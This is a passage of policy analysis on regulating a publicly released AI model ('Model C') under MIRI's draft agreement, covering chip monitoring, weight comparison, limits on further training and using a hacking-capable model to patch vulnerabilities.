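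Companies that offer Model C to the public are easier to regulate than private users. They need many chips, which would be in monitored facilities under MIRI's draft, and they have customers, bank accounts and a reputation. Regulators can also download Model C's original weights, which they can't do with Model A. They could ask a suspicious service and their own copy the same questions and compare the answers. A company could disguise the model by training it further, but the more training it did, the more likely inspectors would be to notice.

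States can also limit heavy further training, as MIRI's draft does, although inspectors would struggle to detect a series of small runs. An accurate clause on Model C would therefore ban distribution, large-scale service and heavy further training, but would not claim that the model had been retired, because private use would continue. Baker and colleagues expect that such limits will eventually fail as chips and methods improve, and that countries will then need better defences against what the models can do. If Model C's dangerous ability is hacking, governments and software companies could start on these defences immediately by running the model on their own systems and repairing the weaknesses it finds.
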